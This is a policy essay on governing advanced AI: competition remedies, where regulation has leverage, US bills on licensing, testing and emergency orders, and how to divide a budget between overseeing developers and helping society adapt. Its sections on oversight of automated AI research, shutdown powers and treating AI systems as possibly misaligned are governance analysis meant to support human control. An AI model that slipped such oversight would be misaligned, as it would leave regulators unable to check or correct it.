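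**Applying competition law.** The most important current case is Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could tie developers to Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia has pledged to keep the site open to other companies' chips. The deal would normally escape European Union merger review, which requires at least two of the firms to each have more than €250 million in sales there, because Hugging Face's annual revenue is only about $150 million. A threshold based on price, which Germany already uses alongside its sales test, would catch deals like this one, where the buyer is paying about 86 times annual revenue. Competition law can also act too late. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their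 rivals in a crash, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act beforehand.

A public fund could broaden ownership by buying shares in AI companies and paying every citizen a dividend. If citizens owned a third of the supplier in the pricing example, they would get back a little over 4 of its gain of 13. But the fund would have to buy at a price that already includes the profits investors expect, and shares may bring income without control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the company's founders to run it indefinitely through a special class of share, however many ordinary shares other people buy. A fund that lives on monopoly profits would also give the government a reason to protect the monopoly, so competition law should come first.

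**Protecting democratic decisions.** Governments can limit political spending by AI suppliers, keep enough expert staff to question an AI system's advice, and guarantee citizens an appeal to a human official. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism, and note that publishers cannot bargain collectively with those companies. These protections can fail in practice. An official who handles 300 appeals a day will approve whatever the system recommends, and newspapers that depend on the tax may hesitate to criticise the government that distributes it or the companies that pay it. An independent body should distribute the money, and agencies should publish how often appeals succeed. This work is last on the list because it takes longest, but drafting can begin at once.

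### Where the remedies conflict

Spreading access weakens a monopoly, but it can also spread dangerous capability. An open model as good as the leader's would keep the price in the example near 2, but criminals could use it too. Limits on who can build powerful AI have the opposite effects. If a model is too dangerous to release openly, a regulator could require its developer to sell access to competing application makers on the same terms its own products get, while still monitoring for misuse. This would protect competition among applications but not among models.

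Safety and competition also clash over agreements between developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration is reasonably suspicious, because companies that agree to release fewer models could also keep prices high. But without any exemption, a developer that wants to slow down may have to do it alone. A narrow exemption with an expiry date could let companies agree on safety tests and the pace of training with a government official present. Agreements on prices or customers would remain illegal.

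### Concentration on the two routes

| | Automated research | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Whoever controls the leading system, whether executives, a few staff or a government | Owners of models, chips, data centres and sales channels |
| How fast | Months, once research speeds itself up | Years or decades, as contracts and habits build up |
| How visibly | Outsiders may see little until someone uses the advantage | Prices, contracts and accounts leave a trail, but few single steps look alarming |
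| How reversibly | Rivals or the state may still stop it early; after a seizure of power, perhaps nobody can | Fairly easy at first, then harder as people lose skills and services come to rely on AI |

One company can pursue both automated research and wide deployment. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. If a developer's research accelerated when it was already the main supplier to banks and ministries, it would have a better system than its rivals and customers who could not easily leave. Measures that let customers switch suppliers would therefore be useful even if change came mainly from automated research, provided they were in place before the developer gained its lead.

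Concentration through deployment may never produce an event that forces anyone to act, so governments should set a trigger in advance. For example, if the dependence survey showed that more than a third of critical services relied on one supplier and could not replace it within six months, new public contracts would have to go to other suppliers until the share fell. Agencies would then sometimes have to buy the second-best product. In the pricing example, if the second-best product's work is worth 14 and both products sell for 2, the agency gives up 6 per task to keep an alternative supplier in business.

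## Choosing whom to regulate and when

A rule about training the most capable models is easier to enforce than a rule about public contracts for AI, because it has to reach about five companies rather than thousands of agencies. But the training rule achieves little if most of the harm comes from how agencies use AI. Policy leverage is how much a rule applied at a given point can change the outcome, and it depends on whom the rule reaches and when.

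### Seven points where policy can act

Factories make chips, data centres house them, and developers use the chips to train models, some of which they release. Application makers build products on the models, organisations buy the products, and people use them. The table compares these stages. The numbers of actors are rough estimates, and the authority listed is mostly American or European.

| Point | Actors to reach | What they can conceal | Existing authority | Too late once |
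|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | A few designers and factories, but many resellers | Who ends up with the chips | Export controls | The chips are installed |
| Data centres | Dozens of owners of very large sites | What the chips are computing | Planning and power permits | The site is running |
| Developers | About five at the frontier | Internal models, methods, incidents | State transparency laws, the EU's AI Act | AI runs most of the research and staff can no longer check it |
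| Model release | The same five, plus publishers of open models | Unfavourable test results | Export controls, an unpublished US framework | Others have copied the weights |
| Application makers | Thousands | Which model they use, how often it errs | Consumer and product-safety law | Customers depend on the product |
| Organisations using AI | Millions | How far staff rely on it | Sector regulators, employment law, courts | Skills and alternatives have gone |
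| End users | A billion or more | Most of what they do in private | Criminal law | The harm is done |

Chips are easier to control than software because few factories can make them, but sellers can lose track of them after the sale. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December at which members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, and a senator challenged his earlier statement that he had counted every chip shipped there. Sales records are therefore a weak basis for enforcement unless someone also inspects the data centres where the chips are supposed to be.

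A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much power, and a rule applied there can limit the total amount of computing. But only the developer's own records show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a successor model, because an inspector at the gate can't tell the difference.

The US government already has more influence over the release of AI models than its laws suggest. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration has not published the framework it applies to new models. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or who may read it. Officials can change an unpublished framework quickly, which is useful while the technology is moving fast, but companies can't plan around it and courts can hardly review it.

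### Where leverage lies on each view

If AI's largest effects will come first from automated research, developers are the last place regulators can intervene before those effects begin. Developers are also few and need enormous numbers of chips, so a regulator can check a company's reports about its research against its electricity use and chip purchases. These checks become less useful as dangerous work requires less computing, which is why people who hold the research-led view want to act soon.

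If the largest effects will come from use across the economy, a developer is a poor place to apply most rules. The same model can help one landlord write letters and help another reject tenants unfairly, and the developer usually knows about neither. The leverage lies with institutions that can see the particular case:

- **Sector regulators** can set conditions for a use, such as an error rate or a human check, and withdraw permission.
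- **Courts** can compensate people after harm and so give companies a reason to prevent it, though a case may take years.
- **Employers** decide whether AI assists staff or replaces them, and unions can bargain over it.
- **Public buyers** can put requirements into contracts without waiting for a new law. A health service that buys software for 200 hospitals can demand error reports from every bidder.

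Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, would start by applying existing laws to AI within each industry. The hard part is dividing responsibility. If a hospital's AI misses a tumour, the fault may lie in the model or in how the hospital set it up. Lorica also doubts that insurers can price such risks with so little history. A buyer can make fault easier to determine by requiring the supplier to record which version of the model ran and with what instructions.

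### Rules triggered by compute, company or use

A compute-based rule applies to models trained with more than a set number of operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26, as California does, and also counts later substantial modifications of the model toward that total. A developer knows before it starts training whether its model will exceed the threshold.

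The trouble is that better methods achieve the same result with less computing. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a rate chosen for illustration. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

or one ninth as much. A company could then build an equally capable model without coming anywhere near the threshold. If the original training run cost $90 million, to invent a figure, the later one would cost $10 million even if chips got no cheaper, and many more organisations could afford it.

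The real rate may be similar or higher. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Its range of 5 to 14 months means a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The data end before reasoning models and the acceleration of 2026, so the paper probably underestimates the rate for today's leading developers.

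How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. A fixed number can identify the leading developers for years, because their largest training runs keep growing. But a threshold meant to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have to fall over time, and would eventually cover universities and small firms. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the July bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds. It mentions no power to lower them, so the bill was suited to tracking the leading developers.

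Company-based rules avoid this decay because they depend on the size of the business. The July bill defines a "large" developer as one that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would need a safety framework and an annual audit, and very large ones would also need continuous assessment by an outside body. Such a rule can cover everything a company does, including research with models it never releases.

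A company has to meet both the spending test and the revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report serious incidents but would not need a framework or an audit. This is a bad gap on the research-led view, because a laboratory with no customers may be the one using all its chips for automated research. Letting companies qualify on either spending or revenue would close the gap.

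Use-based rules apply to a task, such as screening job applicants, regardless of the model's size or who made it, so they also cover small open models. They miss dangers that arise outside the listed uses, including most of those from a developer's internal work. A legislature could partly fix this by listing automated AI research as a regulated use, so that the rule applied even to small companies doing that research.

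### The three federal proposals

The FRONTIER bill went from discussion draft to introduction in Congress in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but it had not passed by December. By then, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, had revised it, and there were two competing proposals. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a draft. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

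All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have done so for transparency, audits and incident reports.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
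| Safety standards | None that bind | A licence depends on approval | Set by the government |
| Main point of control | The developer | Model release | The developer, before internal or external use |
| Limits on the pace of research | None directly | None directly | Allowed |

MONITOR would turn the administration's unpublished approach into law by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would help with misuse by customers. But a developer could avoid approval by keeping its best model for its own researchers, which is what most worries people who hold the research-led view.

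SAFE AI would go further by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how fast it adds inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research. An agency could adjust such limits as evidence came in, and Congress wouldn't first have to agree on a definition of recursive self-improvement.

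The draft's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. At the illustrative rate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold over those 18 months (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2), so any compute threshold written into the law would be out of date before companies had to obey it.

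The July version of FRONTIER shows how to limit such an emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and only a new finding could renew it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also have made this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds, so they could not improvise with other laws. These safeguards suit both views because a mistaken order would end within months.

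### Who would do the testing

How well a licence or safety standard works depends on the people who check compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, warns that a testing requirement would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each release six models a year, and testing each model takes ten people six weeks. Testing them all would take 1,800 person-weeks a year, or about 40 full-time staff. Testing an equal number of internal models would require another 40.

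The government could find 80 people, though it would be competing with companies that pay far more. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, direct government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a new private industry of assessors. With hundreds of developers, direct testing would be impractical.

Using private assessors creates a conflict of interest. Lorica compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis, when the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. The July version of FRONTIER would have required each very large developer to hire its own assessor, and the government to report annually on whether the assessors were independent. It would be better for the regulator to choose the assessor and bill the developer.

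### A joint committee on automated research

In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes a committee drawn from both chambers of Congress to deal with automated AI research, which it considers a significant and urgent threat. The competing bills support the case for such a committee because they rely on different departments. FRONTIER relies on the Commerce Department, while a Senate bill would have the Energy Department test models. Another House bill, Roll Call reported in September, would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Each department answers to different committees, none of which is responsible for the whole problem.

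*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a similar idea for the Senate alone, which would be easier to create but would leave the House to start its own process. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission that includes people from outside government, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. That commission took about 20 months from its creation to its final report. On a similar schedule, an AI commission would report in mid-2028, and if research is moving at twice its old pace, the models it describes would be out of date by then. Baird accepts that some steps can't wait for a commission, such as putting independent reviewers inside AI companies.

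A joint committee could work faster, but it might fail to agree. In 2011 Congress created one to cut the deficit and guaranteed its proposals a vote, but the committee broke up within months without proposing anything. A committee on automated research would have a better chance with the narrower task of obtaining the evidence that companies have redacted, choosing one agency to lead, and sending both chambers a single text by a fixed date. It would need the power to compel documents, and a few technical staff with security clearance.

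Congressional scrutiny could start before any of the three bills becomes law, because hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's signature. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill needs either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. In September, Trump still opposed new restrictions and said the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written by a law firm for its clients, advises both developers and companies that use AI to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to check their voluntary commitments against what they tell regulators.

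### Europe's delay, China's draft and local votes

The EU's AI Act has the most ambitious use-based rules. They place duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control the safety of a product. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the duties for uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

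On the deployment-led view, the postponement is a real loss, since employers will spend 16 more months buying systems and building habits around them before the duties apply. The delay could still be worthwhile if regulators use it to finish technical standards, because companies can't comply with a duty until they know what it requires. Meanwhile, national authorities can apply existing law on discrimination and data protection. On the research-led view, the postponement changes almost nothing, because the high-risk duties weren't meant to cover a developer's own research.

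China's draft export controls would regulate how developers supply AI technology to foreign users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas. It would not restrict access through a website, an app or a programming interface, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. A foreign bank could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model on the supplier's servers but might not be able to run its own copy. That would make the bank more dependent on the supplier and give China a way to apply pressure later. The controls would do little to slow research inside China.

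American voters used control over land, the oldest form of authority in the table. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

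These votes can delay a project or move it to another county, and if enough places refuse, they can slow the growth of computing as a whole. But they are a poor way to limit automated research, because a developer short of chips decides what to cut, and it might keep its own experiments running and turn customers away. Local restrictions could therefore slow wide deployment more than research. A state that wanted to influence research could instead require developers seeking permits for new sites to disclose how they divide their computing between customers and experiments.

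### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments can't inspect a frontier developer because none is based in their country, but some control something that developers need. The most advanced chip factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the Dutch government licenses exports of those machines. This gives the Netherlands strong leverage over the next generation of chips but only weak leverage over the present generation, which is already installed. The leverage is also hard to use alone, because allies and customers would press the Netherlands to relent.

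Nearly every country can influence how AI is deployed. It can set the terms on which its hospitals, banks and ministries buy AI, and small countries could agree on common terms so that a supplier would lose more by refusing them. A government that hosts a foreign company's data centre can also require access to its records as a condition of the permit. But a developer that keeps its strongest model internal needs no foreign customers for it. If change comes mainly from automated research, a small country's purchasing power may therefore give it the least influence during the most dangerous period.

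Diplomacy matters more in that case. A country with skilled evaluators can offer to test models jointly, and one that neither leading power distrusts could host inspections under an agreement between the two powers. Conner's open questions matter here because nobody outside the arrangement knows whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. A government that relies on early access to American models for its own tests should ask Washington now and get the answer in writing. For most of these countries, sector regulators and public contracts are still the best place to start, because governments can use them without anyone's permission.

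### Does leverage fall as AI spreads?

The usual argument for regulating developers early is that control gets harder with every new copy, customer and competitor. The counterargument is that wide use also creates people with a reason to act: voters who dislike a data centre, regulators who receive complaints, and customers who can sue. The data centre votes support this counterargument, as does a letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed it alongside groups that specialise in AI safety. The signatories asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and wanted states to keep the right to go further.

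A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose every actor has a 95% chance of obeying a rule, independently of the others. If one failure is enough to cause the harm, for example by letting criminals copy a model that can design weapons, everyone has to obey. With five developers, the chance of that is

0.95^5 ≈ 77%

and with 50 it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Here leverage does collapse as the capability spreads, and no number of angry voters can restore it afterwards.

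If the harm instead adds up case by case, as with unfair hiring software, 95% compliance prevents roughly 95% of it whether there are 50 employers or 50,000. More users then mean more complaints, court cases and evidence about which products fail, so leverage can grow for some years. It shrinks again if organisations can no longer work without the product.

Wide use can also create public pressure to regulate developers, since people who encounter AI at work or through their children's chatbots elect the legislators. But ARI's letter drew mainly on the summer's incidents with AI agents and on whistleblowers, so wide use was not the main cause of that alarm. Public pressure also takes time to become law. A voter who becomes worried in 2027 has to wait until November 2028 to vote for a new Congress. That is soon enough to change how employers use hiring software, but it may be too late to affect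 the first fully automated research programme.

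## Dividing effort when the route is unknown

Ministries and foundations have to settle next year's budget before anyone knows which route AI will take. They can still plan sensibly, because some measures are worth paying for on either route, and because money can move later if the people in charge agree in advance when to move it. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate measures from both programmes: inspecting developers and limiting automated research from one, and stronger institutions, support for workers and competition policy from the other.
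2. Write down what each measure would do if change came mainly from automated research, and what it would do if change came mainly from wide deployment.
3. Fund the measures that help in both cases, at the size they need to work.
4. Divide most of the remaining money between the two programmes and keep some in reserve.
5. Agree on the conditions that will release the reserve or move money from one programme to the other.

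### Sorting the measures

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy robust if it stays helpful, or at least harmless, when its main assumptions turn out to be wrong. But a harmless measure still costs money, so a budget should separately label measures that would help on one route but only waste money on the other.

| Measure | If change is research-led | If change is deployment-led | Mark |
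|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in government | Can inspect developers | Can advise regulators and public buyers | Robust |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Reveal what internal agents have done | Reveal faults in products | Robust |
| Better software security in hospitals and utilities | Limits harm from a sudden rise in hacking ability | Limits everyday crime | Robust |
| Technology to verify how others use their chips | Makes a joint slowdown possible | Has little use | Research-led only |
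| Retraining | Is too slow for a sudden loss of jobs | Helps people change occupation | Deployment-led only |
| Funding for open models | May spread a system nobody can control | Adds competition and independent research | Conflict |
| Licences to build powerful AI | Keep dangerous systems in few hands | Protect a few suppliers from competition | Conflict |

The marks depend on who assigns them. The Institute for Progress chose 23 measures for dealing with automated research by applying five criteria. Each measure should:

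- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid penalising cautious developers and countries
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

These criteria are good, but the list they produced includes tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Narayanan and Kapoor class such controls as nonproliferation, which they expect to do harm if AI is a normal technology. Someone from each camp should therefore judge separately whether each measure helps or harms. If they disagree, the planner should treat the measure as a conflict, even if its sponsors describe it differently.

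Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise works when measures conflict, and they are right that a weak licensing requirement could fail on both routes. A planner can still choose the version that is easier to undo, such as a one-year requirement for a single dangerous capability rather than a permanent one for all large models.

### What both camps already accept

More measures are robust than the public dispute suggests. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three *AI 2027* authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. The article grew out of a workshop the previous July, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none.

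Both groups agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and they would not let current systems control data centres, nuclear weapons, companies or government decisions on their own. They would require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and strengthen protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to employ more technical experts.

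Each side made a concession that affects how to divide a budget. The *AI 2027* side agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, agreed that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for them. A funder who expects change to come from deployment therefore has good reason to pay for some inspection of developers, and one who expects it to come from automated research has good reason to help hospitals adopt AI for defence.

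The two sides still disagree about how well controls other than alignment will work. *AI 2027* predicts that these will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it treats alignment research as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls can provide much of the protection. The two sides would probably divide a research budget quite differently. *AI 2027* also says it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe.

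Agreement between the two groups doesn't make their forecast correct. Both expected that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Progress has been faster in 2026, so that forecast now looks less likely to hold. The shared list of measures is more reliable than the shared forecast because each group has its own reasons for supporting the measures.

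Politicians have also started to look for such measures. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, together with security and industry experts to discuss warning signs and "no-regrets" actions.

### Can a budget do without probabilities?

After covering the robust measures, a planner has to divide the remaining effort. An obvious way is to estimate how likely each danger is and allocate effort accordingly. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against doing this for the risk of human extinction.

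Every estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI is a guess, because there are no comparable past events and no reliable model. By contrast, insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid because they know the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. The guesses about AI varied widely in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and specialist forecasters had a median of 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

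A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster was better.

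They also object on political grounds. They believe that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, a principle called value pluralism. They point out that the 2024 debate over California's AI safety bill united its opponents, who included scholars with no company to protect. Supporters of a measure that looks like overreach can therefore lose goodwill that they need for robust measures.

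*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has already made a vague estimate, and that governments have to divide resources among risks anyway. Numerical estimates also make it possible to work out how much an event should change someone's view. Suppose an optimist puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the optimist had given such an attack a 1% chance and the pessimist had given it 80%, the optimist's estimate could rise as much as a hundredfold, but the pessimist's by a quarter at most.

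A budget implies a judgment about how likely each risk is and how well each measure works. A government that spends nothing on inspecting developers is acting as if dangerous automated research were unlikely, or as if inspection were useless. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether those policies should also help on balance if the risk is high, and a robust policy has to help in both cases.

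The two positions are closer than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones and economic effects if the outcome is clear enough to judge. Forecasting which route AI will take is more like making those forecasts than like estimating the chance of extinction. A planner also seldom needs to know the precise probability, only whether it is above or below the level at which the best choice changes.

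### A table of losses

A planner can find that level by estimating how much harm would remain on each route under each budget. The losses here are invented, in arbitrary units, for a case where the robust measures are already funded.

| Use of the remaining money | Loss if research-led | Loss if deployment-led | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight inside developers only | 20 | 60 | 45 |
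| Societal adaptation only | 90 | 15 | 70 |
| A split | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that change is research-led. The expected loss is the average of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities:

- oversight only: 20p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 40p
- adaptation only: 90p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 75p
- split: 40p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 10p

The split has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 23% and 60%. Below that range adaptation alone is best, and above it oversight alone is best. Two officials who put p at 25% and 55% should therefore both support the split, even though they disagree a great deal about the future.

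Regret is the planner's loss minus the lowest loss possible on the route AI actually took. If the planner funds only oversight and change is deployment-led, the loss is 60. Funding only adaptation would have kept it to 15, so the regret is 45. The split has the smallest maximum regret, 20, and the planner can work this out without any probabilities, which makes regret attractive to anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts.

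However, the rule of least regret can choose badly because it ignores probabilities. If there were only a 1% chance that change was research-led, the rule would still choose the split, with an expected loss of about 30, even though adaptation alone would have an expected loss of about 16. The rule also depends on the estimated losses, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider as uncertain as the probabilities. A planner should therefore vary each number in turn and check whether the choice stays the same.

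Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against looking for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different ideas of how technology changes society. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. That is a good argument against a forecast that mixes the two views, but not against splitting a budget between them, since preparing for both possibilities doesn't require expecting a mixture.

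### What better evidence is worth

At even odds, the split has an expected loss of 35. If the planner could learn the route before spending anything, the loss would be 20 half the time and 15 the other half, or 17.5 on average. Perfect information would therefore halve the expected loss.

Real evidence is worth much less. Suppose a study identifies the right route 80% of the time. If it points to automated research, p rises from 50% to 80% and the planner funds only oversight, for an expected loss of 28. If it points to wide deployment, p falls to 20% and the planner funds only adaptation, for an expected loss of 30. The average is 29, so the study reduces the expected loss by 6. A study that is right 60% of the time saves nothing, because p moves only to 60% or 40%, and no other allocation does better than the split.

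Evidence about the route may be weak. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that people who expected slow progress and people who expected fast progress could each explain away unwelcome results. If an AI model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the first group took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the second blamed clumsy software that someone would soon improve. The workshop therefore concluded that new data might neither reveal an intelligence explosion in advance nor rule one out.

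Evidence that doesn't settle the route can still improve the estimates of loss. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data AI systems need to learn a new task. If systems that automate AI research still need large amounts of data for each new field, governments will have some time to act between the automation of research and its largest effects elsewhere. If the systems need very little data, the loss from neglecting oversight is higher than estimated.

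Narayanan and Kapoor would count better evidence as a benefit of any policy that produces it. They note how little anyone knows about how criminals use AI. A grant to study this would help planners choose defences for either route, but they shouldn't hold back the whole budget while waiting for such studies.

### When half a programme achieves nothing

The case for the split depends on half-funded oversight doing about half the work. Suppose that it fails instead, so that the split loses 70 if change is research-led. At even odds the expected losses become:

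- oversight only: 40
- adaptation only: 52.5
- split: 50

Oversight alone is now best, and the split is no longer best at any probability. Adaptation alone is best if p is below about 39%, and oversight alone is best if p is above that. Oversight alone also has the smallest maximum regret, 45 compared with 50 for the split. Knowing the route would now save 22.5 instead of 17.5, because the planner no longer has a good way to hedge.

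Many programmes achieve little below a minimum level of resources. An inspection team that can examine only half of a developer's models may miss the one that matters. The Institute for Progress asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. If legislators provide half that sum as a compromise, they could end up with an office that writes reports but doesn't carry out inspections.

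A planner should find out the smallest budget at which each programme would work. If the money can't cover both minimums, the planner should fund one programme properly and find a partner to fund the other. Two foundations that each specialise in one programme can support both, even if neither has enough money to do so alone.

If the planner can correct mistakes later, the money should go first where delay does the most lasting damage. Suppose the planner will learn the route after one year and can then move all the money. If change is deployment-led, a year spent only on oversight does moderate damage, since most adaptation takes many years anyway, and being able to switch cuts the loss from 60 to 25. If change is research-led, a year spent only on adaptation is much harder to make up, and being able to switch cuts the loss only from 90 to 80. Starting with oversight is then better than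 starting with adaptation whenever p, the probability that change is research-led, is above about 14%, compared with 39% when the planner could not switch.

Giving priority to harms that are hard to reverse doesn't always favour oversight. A young person who never gets a first job loses experience that later support may not replace, and a public service that dismisses its skilled staff may never get them back. Planners should judge how reversible the harm is for each measure rather than for a whole programme.

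Lead times also determine what can wait. The Institute for Progress points out that would-be biological attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders depend on factories and equipment. It proposes $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens early. A government can't build such a system in the weeks after a warning, so it should not hold this money in reserve.

### Triggers for moving money

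The same reasoning determines where to set a trigger. Suppose a government wants a full inspection team in place before AI progress reaches five times its old pace, and the pace doubles every year. Hiring and training the team takes 12 months, and figures on the pace arrive four months late. The trigger must then correspond to the pace 16 months before the deadline:

5 / 2^(16/12) ≈ 2

METR has estimated that Anthropic is moving at about twice its old pace, so on these assumptions the government should start hiring now. A trigger at three times the old pace would leave less than five months after the figures arrived, which is enough time to call in assessors already under contract but not to train new ones.

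Some indicators arrive too late to be useful. Toner and colleagues warn that employment figures may lag behind fast automation, since a developer can sideline its researchers long before it dismisses them. Tests of the hardest research tasks, such as setting the direction of a whole laboratory, may show little progress until shortly before full automation. A better early sign is how quickly AI moves from writing code to running experiments, and then to proposing them.

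Other useful data are confidential. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up private reporting for several of their metrics, including AI's role in high-stakes research decisions. Governments could then publish industry totals without revealing any company's figures to its rivals.

Here are some sample triggers, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Trigger | Owner | Data source | Action | Expiry |
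|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at a leading developer reaches three times the old pace without faster growth in compute | Head of the AI safety office | Outside evaluators | Move half the reserve to oversight and call in assessors under contract | After 12 months, unless renewed |
| For two quarters running, AI takes part in more high-stakes research decisions and reviewers miss more errors | Chief inspector of AI developers | Confidential reports from developers | Inspect the developer within 30 days | After two quarters of improvement |
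| AI affects 10% of working hours, and the pace of research has not risen for a year | Head of the employment service | Workforce survey and outside evaluators | Move half the reserve to retraining and sector regulators | After two years, unless renewed |
| An open model gives substantial new help with making a biological weapon | Head of the health security agency | Government tests | Suspend public funding for open models that are at least as capable | After six months, unless new tests confirm the danger |

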